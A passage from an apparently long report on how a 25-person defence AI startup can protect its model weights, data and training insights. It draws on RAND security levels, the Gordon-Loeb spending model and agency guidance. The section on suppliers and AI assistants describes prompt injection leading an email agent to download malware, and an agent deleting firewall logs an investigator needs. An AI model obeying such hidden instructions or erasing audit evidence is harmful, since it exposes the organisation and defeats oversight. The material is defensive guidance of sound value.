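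The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect US government and critical networks, reached much the same conclusion. Its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), emailed to subscribers on 1 December, states that the tools let attackers work faster and hit more targets, using the same methods and exploiting the same flaws as before. CISA recommends long-standing measures, such as prompt updates, stronger login checks and fewer machines exposed to the internet. It also advises defenders to watch for sudden bursts of activity and for security software that has stopped working.

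This is encouraging for small companies, because it means they do not need a new kind of defence. But the NCSC's claim is about what good practice could prevent, and a company without security staff may not manage good practice everywhere. The example company has 375 accounts on its cloud services. If it protects 99% of them properly, three or four are still weak. A human attacker might give up before finding one, but an AI agent can try them all overnight. The company would do better to close unused accounts and put the rest behind a single login than to perfect the settings on each.

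Some of the autumn's evidence fits the NCSC's description less well. According to Greig, Amazon reported that Chinese hackers had allegedly used Cairn to find a zero-day vulnerability while breaking into several Asian universities. In the Italian cases, the agents sometimes wrote new malicious code during the attack to get past security tools. Prompt updates cannot stop an intruder from getting in through a zero-day, but good practice can limit what the intruder reaches afterwards.

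A week later, the NCSC warned more urgently in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in the most advanced AI models changes the risk for all organisations. This is consistent with the earlier post, because the autumn's attackers relied largely on cheap, openly available models, and the agency could reasonably expect stronger ones to do more. The advice of November 2026 may therefore not remain sufficient for a small company for long.

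The rise in AI-run attacks is probably real. On 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, British, American, Canadian, Swiss, Italian and German agencies were reporting such attacks or warning about them. CrowdStrike counted roughly 45 attacks by AI agents in September and 126 in October, with the month not quite over. Part of that increase may come from analysts learning to recognise ARTEX, since attacks they could not recognise in September would not have been counted.

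The number of small defence AI companies affected by the attacks is unknown. CISA reports "numerous" incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure organisations. The US government classes the defence industry as critical infrastructure, so suppliers could be among the victims, but the alert does not break down the incidents. A CISA spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected. Governments and listed companies often have to disclose a breach publicly, while a private startup may have to tell only its customer and the authorities.

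The evidence also over-represents careless attackers. CrowdStrike learned much of what it knows about Vapor Panda because the group left a server open, and the NCSC can describe only attacks that somebody noticed. Both accounts would miss an AI attack tool that worked slowly and quietly, and such a tool would be most likely to go unnoticed at a company where nobody reads the logs.

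## Threat models and the economics of protection

A company of 25 people has to choose which attackers to plan for and how much to spend on stopping them. RAND, a US research organisation, has studied which attackers to plan for, mostly for the largest AI developers. Economists have a simple model of how much to spend, which also explains why a sensible company will spend less on security than its customers would like.

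### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists 38 methods that could help somebody steal a model's weights. The list draws on published cases and interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. Attackers have used the vast majority of these methods against real organisations.

| Kind of attack | Number of vectors | Example |
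|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting a flaw that the company has not patched |
| Misusing passwords and keys | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Breaking the access controls | 4 | Exploiting a flaw in the login software |
| Going around the access controls | 3 | Finding a second, less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Rebuilding a model from its answers |
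| Reaching closed-off data or networks | 3 | Tapping a communications line |
| Physical access | 7 | Planting a small device in the office |
| Attacks through suppliers | 3 | Breaking into a vendor that holds the company's information |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee, or getting an accomplice hired |

Only five of the 38 attacks are specific to AI. Most of the others would work just as well against a law firm. The zero-days that China-linked groups use against firewalls belong in the first row, and the three false engineers at the California contractor in the last.

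RAND warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. A company with an excellent firewall, for example, can still lose data to an engineer who has taken a bribe.

### Five attackers and five levels

RAND divides attacks into five classes by the people, time and money behind them. Each class has a matching security level, which describes what a company would need to stop most attacks of that class. Each level also includes the requirements of the levels below it.

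| Level | Attacks it should stop | Resources behind the attack | Main demands, on top of the lower levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Two-step login, regular updates, backups, access logs, basic staff training |
| 2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights only on servers, hardware security keys, tracking of copies, outside tests, qualified staff always available |
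| 3 | Attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Access to the weights only through a restricted program, approval by more than one person, an insider-threat programme, NIST SP 800-171, two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave it, checks on investors, four independent layers |
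| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

The classes describe operations, so the same hackers can appear in several of them. Murky Panda spent very little on each target of its password sweep, and level 2 should stop an attack like that. If the group spent a year on one company, that company would need level 4. A small company that reaches level 2 is therefore safe from much state-linked hacking, as long as no state takes a particular interest in it.

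Level 2 does not protect against insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. Defending against an employee like Chenguang Gong, who copied his employer's sensor files, would require level 3.

The levels rest on expert opinion. RAND asked its experts how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each method against an average technology company. They largely agreed about weak attackers and about levels 1 and 2, but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought level 3 would keep everyone out, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. RAND did not compare breach rates at companies on different levels, so the table does not give the probability that a company's data will be stolen.

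A company may also face many attacks. If each attack has a 5% chance of success and the attacks are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will succeed.

### What has changed since 2024

AI attack tools let attackers do more with the budgets in RAND's table. The estimated $420 of AI use in one Vapor Panda intrusion is less than half the budget RAND gives an amateur. An amateur would still lack the group's servers and experience, but a company that planned only for amateurs in 2024 should probably now plan for attacks that used to require a professional. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, also expects AI models to make poorly resourced attackers more dangerous.

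Defences have improved more slowly. Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security*, a May 2025 talk on protecting data centres and model weights, that most leading AI laboratories were just finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, and that some were well behind. Thiergart helps lead a task force on level 5 and talks to these companies, but this was a personal estimate and is now 18 months old. If it was roughly right, companies with billions of dollars were then about as secure as a well-run startup might hope to be.

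RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve level 5. More than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, chip suppliers and national security officials, are now working on a plan and a standard for it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

Confidential computing, a level 4 measure, has become more practical. It keeps data in a protected part of the processor while processing it, so that even someone who controls the rest of the machine should not be able to read it. RAND considered it unready for everyday use in mid-2024. A year later, another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), reported that new AI chips offered it, but that nobody had used it on the scale of the largest training runs. The example company does not need that scale, so it may be able to adopt the measure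 before the big laboratories do.

### Why ideas are harder to contain than files

People can use a model without seeing its weights. For example, a program on a locked-down server can load the weights, take in video and return a list of vehicles, and none of the engineers who rely on it need to be able to copy the weights. Algorithmic insights can't be hidden from their users in this way, because an engineer has to know a training method to use it.

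*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights with the help of 20 experts. It keeps the five classes of attacker and lists 44 attack vectors. Six of these are new, including former employees, people who read a screen over someone's shoulder, and outsiders who draw out secrets in friendly conversation.

How easily an insight leaks depends on how complicated it is, how many people need it, where they have recorded it, and whether outsiders can work it out from the product. Suppose the example company has found a training method that makes its model work at dusk. The method takes two sentences to explain, four engineers know it, and it appears in a notebook, a chat channel and the code. Securing the model's weights, even perfectly, would not protect any of those copies.

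The most valuable insights can be easy to steal. Thiergart notes that they may amount to a couple of lines of code. Participants in the 2026 study pointed out that the attention mechanism, the idea behind today's language models, could have leaked in a conversation at a party.

A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but needs data, computers and engineers to apply a stolen insight. A criminal gang would have to find a buyer for the dusk method, while a foreign army with its own drone video could use the method to improve every model it later trained. Insights also lose value over time. If competitors are likely to discover the method within six months, the company has little reason to spend heavily on guarding it for five years.

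Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose, as their main defence, dividing knowledge so that few people hold all of it. At level 2 this is an informal habit of telling people only what their work requires. Level 3 adds labelled documents, formal groups and a ban on personal devices. By level 5, nobody may work in more than one of the most secret groups, and staff might live on site.

Strict compartmentalisation makes little sense in a small company. If the company splits the four engineers who build its model into two pairs, each engineer has only one colleague who can check their work, and a single resignation could halt half the project. Informal limits on access are still worthwhile, because salespeople, investors and the drone maker can all do their jobs without the training notes.

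Several of the methods that the experts thought even the weakest attackers could use depend on a company's own mistakes, such as exposed passwords, wrong settings and careless handling of departing staff. A company without a security department can correct some of these mistakes in a week.

### Where the example company stands

The example company probably falls short of level 1 today, because an engineer manages its user accounts in their spare time. It could get there fairly quickly, mostly by turning on features it already pays for. RAND observes that organisations gain many protections just by using modern cloud services, and advises those at this level to rely on existing products rather than build their own. Reaching level 1 would stop hobbyists and the crudest automated attacks.

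Level 2 would stop most professional hackers who are looking for an easy target. The company could carry out much of the technical list itself, but it could not keep qualified staff on duty at all times. A week has 168 hours, so covering one post round the clock takes more than four full-time employees, or about a sixth of the workforce. The company would have to buy monitoring, independent tests and emergency help from outside.

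The company must already follow NIST SP 800-171 because it holds the Army's video, and RAND includes that standard among dozens of level 3 measures. So the company has a legal duty to meet part of level 3 while it still lacks parts of level 2. It could also satisfy all 110 of the standard's requirements and leave the weights poorly protected, if it decided that they were not CUI.

The rest of level 3 includes a well-funded team of elite outside testers and security staff who have dealt with state hackers. A firm with $4 million in revenue can't afford these, but it can still adopt individual measures, such as restricting access to its model weights. RAND's experts disagreed about whether a big laboratory could cut the number of people with access to its weights to the low tens. The example company has only 25 employees and could limit access to three.

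The company cannot reach level 4. An attacker in that class may spend $10 million on one operation, two and a half times what the company earns in a year. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 such operations a year, but few would use one on this company unless they badly wanted its model or saw the company as a way into the Army's systems. If the Army believed that a state had that much interest, it would have to give the company a protected place to work.

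### A framework for much bigger companies

RAND's framework may not suit small defence AI companies, because the 2024 study covers only frontier models, meaning those at least as capable as the most advanced of their time. It also assumes that the models' weights fill terabytes of storage, and several of its recommendations depend on that assumption.

If a company limits outgoing data to one megabit per second, a thief would need about six months to extract two terabytes of weights, and somebody would probably notice. If the example company's model takes up 200 megabytes, extracting it at the same rate would take only 27 minutes. A small company therefore has to stop thieves from reaching the file, because it will have almost no time to catch them while they transfer it.

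A company cannot fully follow the level 2 rule that weights stay on servers if its product runs on a drone. RAND does consider models that run on a customer's premises, but a drone may crash in enemy-held territory. The company can keep its own copies on servers, but protecting the copy on the drone depends on the drone's hardware, and therefore on the contractor that builds the drone.

RAND also leaves out training data, partly because big developers often collect it from public sources, but much of the example company's data belongs to the Army. The study does not set out to cover tampering either, the kind of attack that led the German army to ground its Quantum Systems drones. A company that used only RAND's list might protect its weights well and still send its customer a poisoned update.

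RAND's order of measures can also be wrong for a startup. RAND puts checks on investors at level 4, alongside specialised hardware, but a company that depends on outside capital needs those checks before its first funding round.

RAND's attacker classes, most of its attack methods and its advice to keep few copies of anything valuable also apply to small companies. Levels 1 and 2 are largely ordinary good practice, whatever the size of the model. The level numbers do not transfer well, however. RAND describes its lists as neither a complete standard nor a compliance scheme, so a customer should not accept "we are at level 2" as strong evidence of security.

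### How much a company should spend for its own sake

RAND's levels describe what it would take to stop an attacker, but each organisation has to decide whether that protection is worth its price. In 2002, Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a well-known model of that decision, which weighs the cost of security against the losses it prevents.

Let v be the probability of a breach if the company spends nothing extra, L the loss if a breach happens, and z the amount the company spends. One version of the model gives the probability of a breach after spending as

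S(z) = v/(αz + 1)

where α measures how well the money works. If α is 0.00001 per dollar, the first $100,000 halves the risk and the next $100,000 cuts it to a third of its original size. Each further sum achieves less than the one before.

The company's expected cost is its spending plus its expected loss:

C(z) = z + vL/(αz + 1)

The cost is lowest where one more dollar of spending prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives

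1 − αvL/(αz + 1)² = 0, so z* = (√(αvL) − 1)/α

If αvL is 1 or less, the best spend is zero.

If the example company has a 20% chance of a serious breach in a year (v = 0.2), and a breach would cost it $5 million in lost contracts, repairs and legal fees (L), then αvL is 10 and its square root is about 3.16. The best spend is about $216,000, which lowers the chance of a breach to 6.3%. Spending more would cut the risk further, but would cost more than it saved.

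These inputs are illustrative, because nobody knows the true values for a company like this, and the best spend depends heavily on them. If the initial risk were 5% instead of 20%, the best spend would fall to about $58,000. If a breach would cost the company less than $500,000, the best spend would be zero. The model is also based only on average costs, and founders with all their savings in the business might reasonably pay more to avoid ruin.

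### The 37% ceiling and its exceptions

Gordon and Loeb found that, for the two families of breach functions they studied, the optimal spending on protection never exceeds about 37% (1/e, where e ≈ 2.718) of the expected loss without protection. The example company's expected loss is 20% of $5 million, or $1 million, so its optimal spending would be at most about $368,000.

The limit is easy to derive if each dollar cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion. The probability is then v·e^(−kz), where k measures how fast the risk falls. The best spend is ln(kvL)/k, which is ln(kvL)/(kvL) as a share of the expected loss vL. This share peaks at 1/e, when kvL equals e. With the formula used for the example company, the highest possible share is lower, at 25%.

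The ceiling does not hold for every kind of protection. Gordon and Loeb left open whether it applied more widely, and in 2006 Jan Willemson published a counterexample in which the best spend could reach half of the expected loss. Under slightly looser assumptions, it could come arbitrarily close to the entire expected loss. Kjell Hausken showed in the same year that the ceiling can also fail when the first dollars spent achieve little and later ones achieve a lot.

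Security purchases often provide little protection until they are complete. Suppose a separate environment for sensitive work costs $900,000 and would remove the example company's 20% risk entirely, while a half-built one would achieve nothing. Spending the $900,000 makes sense, even though it is 90% of the $1 million expected loss it would avoid. The ceiling is therefore a reasonable check on gradual improvements, but not on projects that work only when finished.

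### The harm that falls on others

The $5 million is only the company's own loss. If a foreign army copies the model and learns to hide its vehicles from it, the US Army has to replace the software and may lose soldiers before it finds out, and the drone maker may lose sales. Suppose the total harm, including the company's loss, is $50 million. Then αvL is 100, the best amount to spend rises to $900,000, and the remaining risk is 2%.

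| Company's spending | Chance of a breach | Company's expected cost, including spending | Expected loss to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20% | $1.00 million | $9.00 million | $10.00 million |
| $216,000 | 6.3% | $0.53 million | $2.85 million | $3.38 million |
| $900,000 | 2% | $1.00 million | $0.90 million | $1.90 million |

The third row is best for society, but it costs the company as much as doing nothing. A careful founder who understands the risk can still choose the second row, because the company would pay for all of the extra protection while most of the benefit would go to others.

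*Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015) showed that counting such harm raises optimal security spending by at most 37% of the expected loss to others. Here that limit is about $3.3 million, and the actual increase is $684,000. The result extends the original model, so it presumably has the same exceptions.

Two other effects may widen the gap. First, owners cannot lose more than their company is worth. If the example company were worth only $3 million, a $5 million loss would bankrupt it, and the owners would have reason to spend about $145,000 on security instead of $216,000. Second, connected companies can rely on one another's efforts. In a thesis, Lentso (2025) models two linked firms and finds that, in one common type of connection, each tends to spend too little because it benefits from the other's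 security, even when the firms can learn from experience.

The argument is weaker where customers already punish bad security. The Army can cancel a contract, and the $5 million includes that possible loss. The harm to others is also very hard to estimate. If the total were $10 million instead of $50 million, the best amount to spend would be about $347,000, and a rule requiring the company to spend $900,000 would waste most of the difference.

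### Which rules would close the gap

Governments have often justified security rules by the need to prevent harm to others. Mitch and colleagues studied how the United States does this in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and interviewed 17 people from government, AI companies and the security industry. They compared four options for AI developers.

| Option | Who would have to comply | Expected security | Burden on industry | What it could mean for the example company |
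|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security standards set by law | Developers of high-risk models | High | Heavy | Probably the lowest tier |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers whose models federal agencies use | Medium | Medium | Covered, in a tier that depends on its data and customers |
| Certification run by the industry | Developers that choose to join | Medium to low | Light | Free to stay out, unless contractors insist on it |
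| Voluntary cooperation with government | Nobody | Low | Light | Possible access to government testers and warnings |

The first two options would treat the example company very differently. Under the legal standards, a developer's tier would depend on how much computing it used to train its model. Developers of models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations would be in the lowest tier. They would register, meet basic requirements and certify themselves. Eight AI chips running for a month, each performing 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would perform about a fiftieth of that number.

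For federal use, the tier would depend on the sensitivity of the data and the decisions involved. The top tier is for Secret and Top Secret data, with military decision-making as an example, and requires the equivalent of RAND's level 5. The example company holds nothing classified, but if officials chose the tier by the software's purpose, they might hold a company of 25 people to a standard that RAND considered unachievable in 2024. Both sets of tiers are only illustrations, but they suggest that computing power is a poor measure of risk for military AI, since a small model that identifies tanks may matter more to an opponent than a large one that writes advertisements.

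Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules can shut out small firms. Many businesses, particularly startups with fewer than 50 employees, report that rules on classified information and contractors' cybersecurity make it hard to enter the defence market, and some have given up on it. Much of the cost is the same whatever a company's size. A bill of $216,000 is 5.4% of the example company's revenue and 0.02% of the revenue of a contractor that earns $1 billion. This difference supports the companies' reports, although they have an interest in lighter rules.

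Flexible rules can be hard for small firms to follow. A company that chooses its own safeguards must also assess its risks and defend its choices, and small health care providers have struggled to do this under US privacy law. A founder without a security team may prefer a list of things to buy and switch on. Voluntary cooperation also takes staff time, because warnings about new threats are of little use if nobody at the company has time to read them.

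Fines would give a small company little reason to comply. Mitch and colleagues suggest capping them at a share of yearly revenue, for example 2%, or $80,000 for the example company. Moving from the second row of the cost table to the third would leave the company about $468,000 worse off, so paying the fine would be cheaper. The threat of losing its contracts would be a much stronger incentive, but a company that could not afford to comply would lose them anyway.

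On the same figures, it could be cheaper for the government to pay for the extra protection itself. Raising the company's security spending from $216,000 to $900,000 would cost $684,000 and cut the expected loss to others by about $1.9 million. If most of that loss would fall on the Army, the Army could pay the entire extra cost, through a higher contract price, a grant or a shared secure workplace, and still save more than $1 million overall. It would also keep a supplier that an unfunded rule might drive out of the market.

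## Official advice applied to a company of 25 people

Unless a government pays for extra protection, a small company is limited to what it can afford. Britain began publishing security advice for technology startups, called Secure Innovation, in 2021. The other members of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) released their own versions in October 2024. Security agencies have since added advice on AI data, AI agents and AI-run attacks, but founders still have to work out how to apply it to model weights or to a drone that may crash behind enemy lines.

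### The first three steps

The NCSC and the agency that later became NPSA consulted young technology companies while writing the guidance, according to Counter Terror Business' *Startups offered help to keep innovations secure*. The NCSC's *Protecting the UK's thriving Research and Innovation sector* lists the guidance's five principles: know the threats, and secure the company's environment, products, partnerships and growth. American founders can start with the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Quick Start Guide* (2024), which has three steps: appoint a security lead on the board, identify the key assets and assess the risks to them.

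The example company should choose a founder as its lead, because the job may involve delaying a release or turning down an investor. The engineer who looks after the laptops can do much of the practical work but can't make those decisions. The company's seven-row list of valuables completes the second step. The founders could do the third by scoring each threat from 1 to 5 for likelihood and for harm, then multiplying the two. A stolen password for the source code might score 4 × 4 = 16, and a burglary 2 × 3 = 6. The scores are guesses, but comparing each founder's scores will show where they disagree.

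British companies can get a free action plan by answering 25 questions online, which takes five to ten minutes. The tool is aimed at technology firms with up to 50 employees, according to Cyber Exchange's *Secure Innovation Personalised Action Plan*. NPSA also offers a tool for estimating the cost of losing an important asset, and *Manage risk and threats*, a page on the UK government's business website, recommends it.

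### What the advice rests on

Secure Innovation is expert judgement that presumably draws on intelligence the agencies cannot publish. In the NCSC's *Five Eyes launch shared security advice campaign for tech startups* (2024), the head of MI5 warns that states such as China are working hard to steal startups' intellectual property, but gives no figures. The agencies see attacks that nobody else does, which is a good reason to take their advice seriously, but a founder cannot check it.

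The five case studies in the NPSA and NCSC booklet come from news reports and a consultancy. None describes a startup that followed the advice and stopped an attack. More than 500 British companies had made an action plan by October 2024, but that figure is the number of completed questionnaires. It does not show how many companies carried out their plans, or whether those that did lost less data.

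The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated network for a fictional company that produces sensitive commercial research. The network followed many recommended practices, and its designers did not deliberately leave a way in. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards against hacking switched off, broke through in all twelve attempts, at a median cost of $168.

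The result is worrying for the example company, which also depends on confidential research, because it suggests that following standard advice will not reliably keep out the most capable models. But the simulated company had no cloud systems, a configuration mistake gave the models more access than intended, and nobody was watching the network. A real company might have noticed the attack and stopped it, so detection and response are worth part of even a small budget.

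The NCSC responded by asking organisations to take unnecessary systems off the internet and to install updates on the rest within hours. It believes any risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date, and expects freely downloadable models to reach similar hacking ability during 2027. The example company should therefore repeat its scoring exercise at least once a year.

### Fewer files in fewer places

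Once the example company has destroyed its last copy of a file, no ransomware gang, insider or intelligence service can steal that file from it. Two engineers could check which files the contract requires the company to keep, then spend two days sorting through the video and the old model versions.

Ordinary deletion may leave the contents on the disk. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the FBI, CISA and three allied agencies, recommends overwriting drives or erasing them cryptographically before reusing them. Cryptographic erasure destroys the key to encrypted data, which leaves the data unreadable. The paper also recommends masking, which replaces sensitive details with realistic false ones. The company could change the coordinates and dates attached to the Army's video before a labelling firm sees it, although someone who knows the area might still recognise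 a bridge in it. Even after the company deletes the video, a model trained on it may reveal something about it.

The files that remain sensitive belong in a separate environment. Suppose eight of the 25 employees need the Army's video, the camera drawings, the source code or the weights. Each of them gets a second laptop and account for this work, with no email or web browsing. Software scans every file that comes in, and a second person approves every file that goes out. If a salesperson types a password into a fake login page, or an engineer opens a fake recruiter's coding test on an ordinary laptop, the attacker reaches only the company's ordinary accounts and laptops.

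The separation fails if one administrator's account controls both halves, because an intruder who steals that account can get into both. It also fails if it is too inconvenient, because an engineer who has to wait an hour for approval to move a file will sooner or later bypass it.

Even the eight people inside should not see everything. For example, three might be allowed to copy the weights, and two might need the camera drawings. These limits reduce what a dishonest employee can take and what an intruder can reach through a stolen account. If access expires after 30 days unless a colleague renews it, forgotten permissions end automatically. CISA advises giving public-facing devices and automated accounts access only to the internal systems they need, because anyone who breaks into a test website can read any data the website has access to.

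None of these measures stops the three people who need the weights from stealing them. The US edition of the NPSA and NCSC guidance lists possible warning signs, including debt, conflicts at work, changed work patterns and unexplained wealth. In a company of 25, somebody will always have debts or be in conflict with a colleague, and hardly any of these people will be thieves. The guidance sensibly recommends helping people with such problems.

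Unusual copying is a better signal. NPSA and NCSC cite the case of an employee of a US agrochemical company who allegedly copied its intellectual property to a memory card after resigning and bought a one-way ticket to China. Officers stopped him before he boarded.

### Laptops, logins and new colleagues

Device-management software lets an administrator control every company laptop from one console. It can encrypt disks, install updates, block unapproved programs and storage devices, and wipe lost laptops. These controls would have hindered Chenguang Gong and the impostors at Company C, the California contractor, but they would not stop somebody from photographing the screen.

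Most stolen logins come from simpler tricks, such as a phishing page that imitates a login page and passes on whatever the victim types, including a six-digit code. A passkey prevents this because it works only at the web address where the employee registered it, so an imitation page gets nothing it can use. The passkey can be stored on a laptop or a small hardware security key. CISA also advises removing older login methods, because an attacker will otherwise use the password the company kept as a backup.

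A passkey may not help if an employee gives a malicious program access to the account, so an administrator still has to vet any program that requests access. A passkey also does not protect a session that is already open on an infected laptop.

Updates are becoming more urgent. In The Record, the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, warns of a "patch wave", a rush of fixes as AI uncovers flaws that have been in software for years. The FBI's *Decide Before the Warning Arrives* cites a security firm's finding that attackers start scanning for a newly announced flaw within 15 minutes. A company of 25 can't keep up with that by hand, so it should set its laptops and firewalls to update automatically. An update may occasionally break something, and an attacker could tamper with one, as happened to Quantum Systems, but outdated software is usually the greater danger.

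The company also needs to know who is using each laptop. NPSA and NCSC suggest up to nine checks on job candidates, such as identity, immigration status, education, references and criminal record, with more checks for riskier roles. Most of these would not have detected the stolen identities at Company C, and the list does not include meeting the candidate.

The example company could bring every new remote employee to the office for a day before granting any access. A founder would compare the person with the photograph on their original documents, watch them complete a programming task, and then give them their laptop. The company should do this for everyone, because singling out applicants by nationality could break discrimination law. Each visit would cost about $1,300 ($1,000 for travel, plus three hours of staff time), a small fraction of what the impostors cost Company C.

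A visit would not catch a genuine employee who later sells a login or pays somebody else to do the work. Regular in-person meetings that include questions about recent code would make it harder for an employee to keep passing off someone else's work as their own.

### What suppliers and AI assistants can read

A company can do little about a supplier's security, but it can decide what the supplier receives. The FBI describes one case in which attackers compromised a provider and then tried to sign in to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. The example company could list what each of its 15 cloud services can read and remove any access the service does not need. The payroll provider, for instance, needs bank details but not access to the shared drive.

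The location of the company holding the data also matters. According to the US edition of the NPSA and NCSC guidance, Chinese law does not let companies refuse to help the intelligence services, and Russia's security service can demand data and forbid the holder to tell its owner. The guidance recommends security clauses in contracts and a plan for getting data back when the work ends. It describes confidentiality agreements as a deterrent and a fallback that is unlikely to stop somebody hostile. A startup can negotiate such terms with a small labelling firm, but a large cloud provider will probably offer it only the standard contract.

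AI agents can use tools and act on what they read without a person directing every step. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, advises organisations never to give agents broad access to sensitive data, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

One danger is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read. The agencies' example is a phishing email that causes an email-monitoring agent to download malware. A coding agent might read similar instructions in an open-source package. Another danger is an agent with more access than the person using it. In one of the agencies' scenarios, an employee outside the IT team asks an agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to do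 both, so it deletes logs an investigator would need.

The example company could give each agent its own account, with keys that nobody else uses, and let it read only the project it is working on. It could also run agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of a computer, under human oversight, as the NCSC advises (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

A strict reading of the agencies' rule would keep agents away from the company's source code, which is what its engineers most want help with. Many founders will refuse to give that up while their competitors use it. As a compromise, the company could run a downloadable coding model inside the separate environment, with no internet connection. An agent that obeyed a hidden instruction to send out the files could not do so. This still gives the agent more access than the agencies recommend, and it could add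 a flaw to the code, so an engineer would have to review its changes.

### Model weights in the office

The company should encrypt the model weights and keep the key in a separate service. When a training server requests the key, the service records who made the request and when. This record must be stored where the three people with access cannot edit it. An unexpected request should alert somebody at once, because a file this small takes minutes to copy.

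NSA recommends AES-256 encryption, the usual industry standard, for data in storage, in transit and during processing. Its advice concerns data and is mainly for organisations that use AI, but it can naturally be extended to weights. NSA also recommends generally giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. On that principle, a list of vehicles that the model found in the Army's video needs the same protection as the video. The principle does not establish whether retrained weights are CUI, but it supports treating them as CUI until the Army answers.

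The company can sign the model so that the drone can detect changes made before release, which encryption does not reveal. To do this, the company computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs the hash with a private key. The drone checks the signature and rejects any file that fails the check. NSA also recommends signing training data and keeping a tamper-proof record of every change, so that engineers can trace a batch of false labels to the account that added it.

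These measures have gaps. A running server holds the weights in readable form unless it uses confidential computing, and an intruder who takes over an approved engineer's session can request the key just as the engineer could. If an attacker alters the model before the company signs it, the altered version will carry a valid signature.

### Model weights on a captured drone

An army that uses the example company's software will lose drones, and some will land nearly intact. The NPSA and NCSC booklet gives only general advice on products, so the company has to work out a plan for lost drones with the drone maker.

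The simplest precaution is to store only the weights and the program that runs them on the drone, leaving out source code, training video and passwords for the Army's test network. The weights should be encrypted, with the key held in a security chip or, better, in memory that is erased when the power fails. With that kind of memory, an operator would load the key before each flight, and anyone who found a drone that had crashed and lost power could not read the weights.

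If the drone's battery is still connected, the key may still be on board. The drone could erase the key after a hard landing, but a rough landing at its own base would then disable a working aircraft. Erasing the key whenever the drone lost contact would be worse, because an opponent could disable the software just by jamming the radio.

An opponent who captures a working drone may not need the weights, because its soldiers can test the software on their own vehicles. Encryption cannot prevent this, so the company should assume that opponents will eventually understand any model in wide use. It could keep its newest model off the drones most likely to be lost, put a slightly different version on each batch to trace leaked copies, and agree with the Army how quickly it will supply a retrained model after a capture. The Army would have to report losses to the company, which it may be reluctant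 to do during a war.

### Backups and a rehearsal

NPSA and NCSC recommend automated backups that are physically and logically separate from the main system, so that an intruder who takes over the company's accounts cannot delete them too. The FBI adds that, where practical, backups should be offline and impossible to alter. An engineer should restore the model and the code to an empty machine every quarter and check that they run. A backup lets the company recover from ransomware and accidents, but it is also another copy that a thief could steal, so the company has to encrypt it and keep the key where it will survive whatever destroys the original data.

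The rehearsal prepares people for an attack that moves too fast for them to meet and discuss it. According to two security firms' figures cited by the FBI, in 2025 criminals took an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first system they reached, and the fastest quarter of intrusions led to data theft within 72 minutes. The FBI advises organisations to decide beforehand which protections will act automatically and what the person on call may do without asking permission.

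At the example company, six people could spend half a day twice a year practising their response to an intrusion. One of them signs in to a practice account, and another tries to shut it down from a phone. The FBI points out that blocking new logins may leave the existing session open, so they check whether the first person can still read files. They then practise saving the logs, calling the Army's contracting officer and restoring the model. A printed list of phone numbers helps them avoid using the company's email, which an intruder may be reading.

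The FBI recommends keeping login and administrator records for at least 90 days. That would have been too short for the intrusion that went unnoticed for more than a year. The records take up little space, so the company might as well keep them for two years. The company should also practise stopping one of its own AI agents. In October 2026 three US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents involving misbehaving agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

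A rehearsal cannot help with an attack that nobody notices. At night the company still depends on automatic locks or an outside monitoring firm.

### What to do first

NPSA and NCSC say that protection can cost less than founders expect, but their booklet gives no prices. The costs for the example company are rough estimates based on $100 an hour for everyone's time.

| Step | Start | What the estimate covers | First-year cost |
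|---|---|---|---|
| Keep less data | First month | Two people for two days | $3,200 |
| Limit access | First month | One day, then two hours a month | $3,200 |
| Managed laptops and passkeys | First month | 50 security keys at $50, software at $10 per laptop per month, 40 hours | $9,500 |
| Meet remote hires | First month | Six visits at $1,300 | $7,800 |
| Backups | First month | Storage at $200 a month, four tests of four hours | $4,000 |
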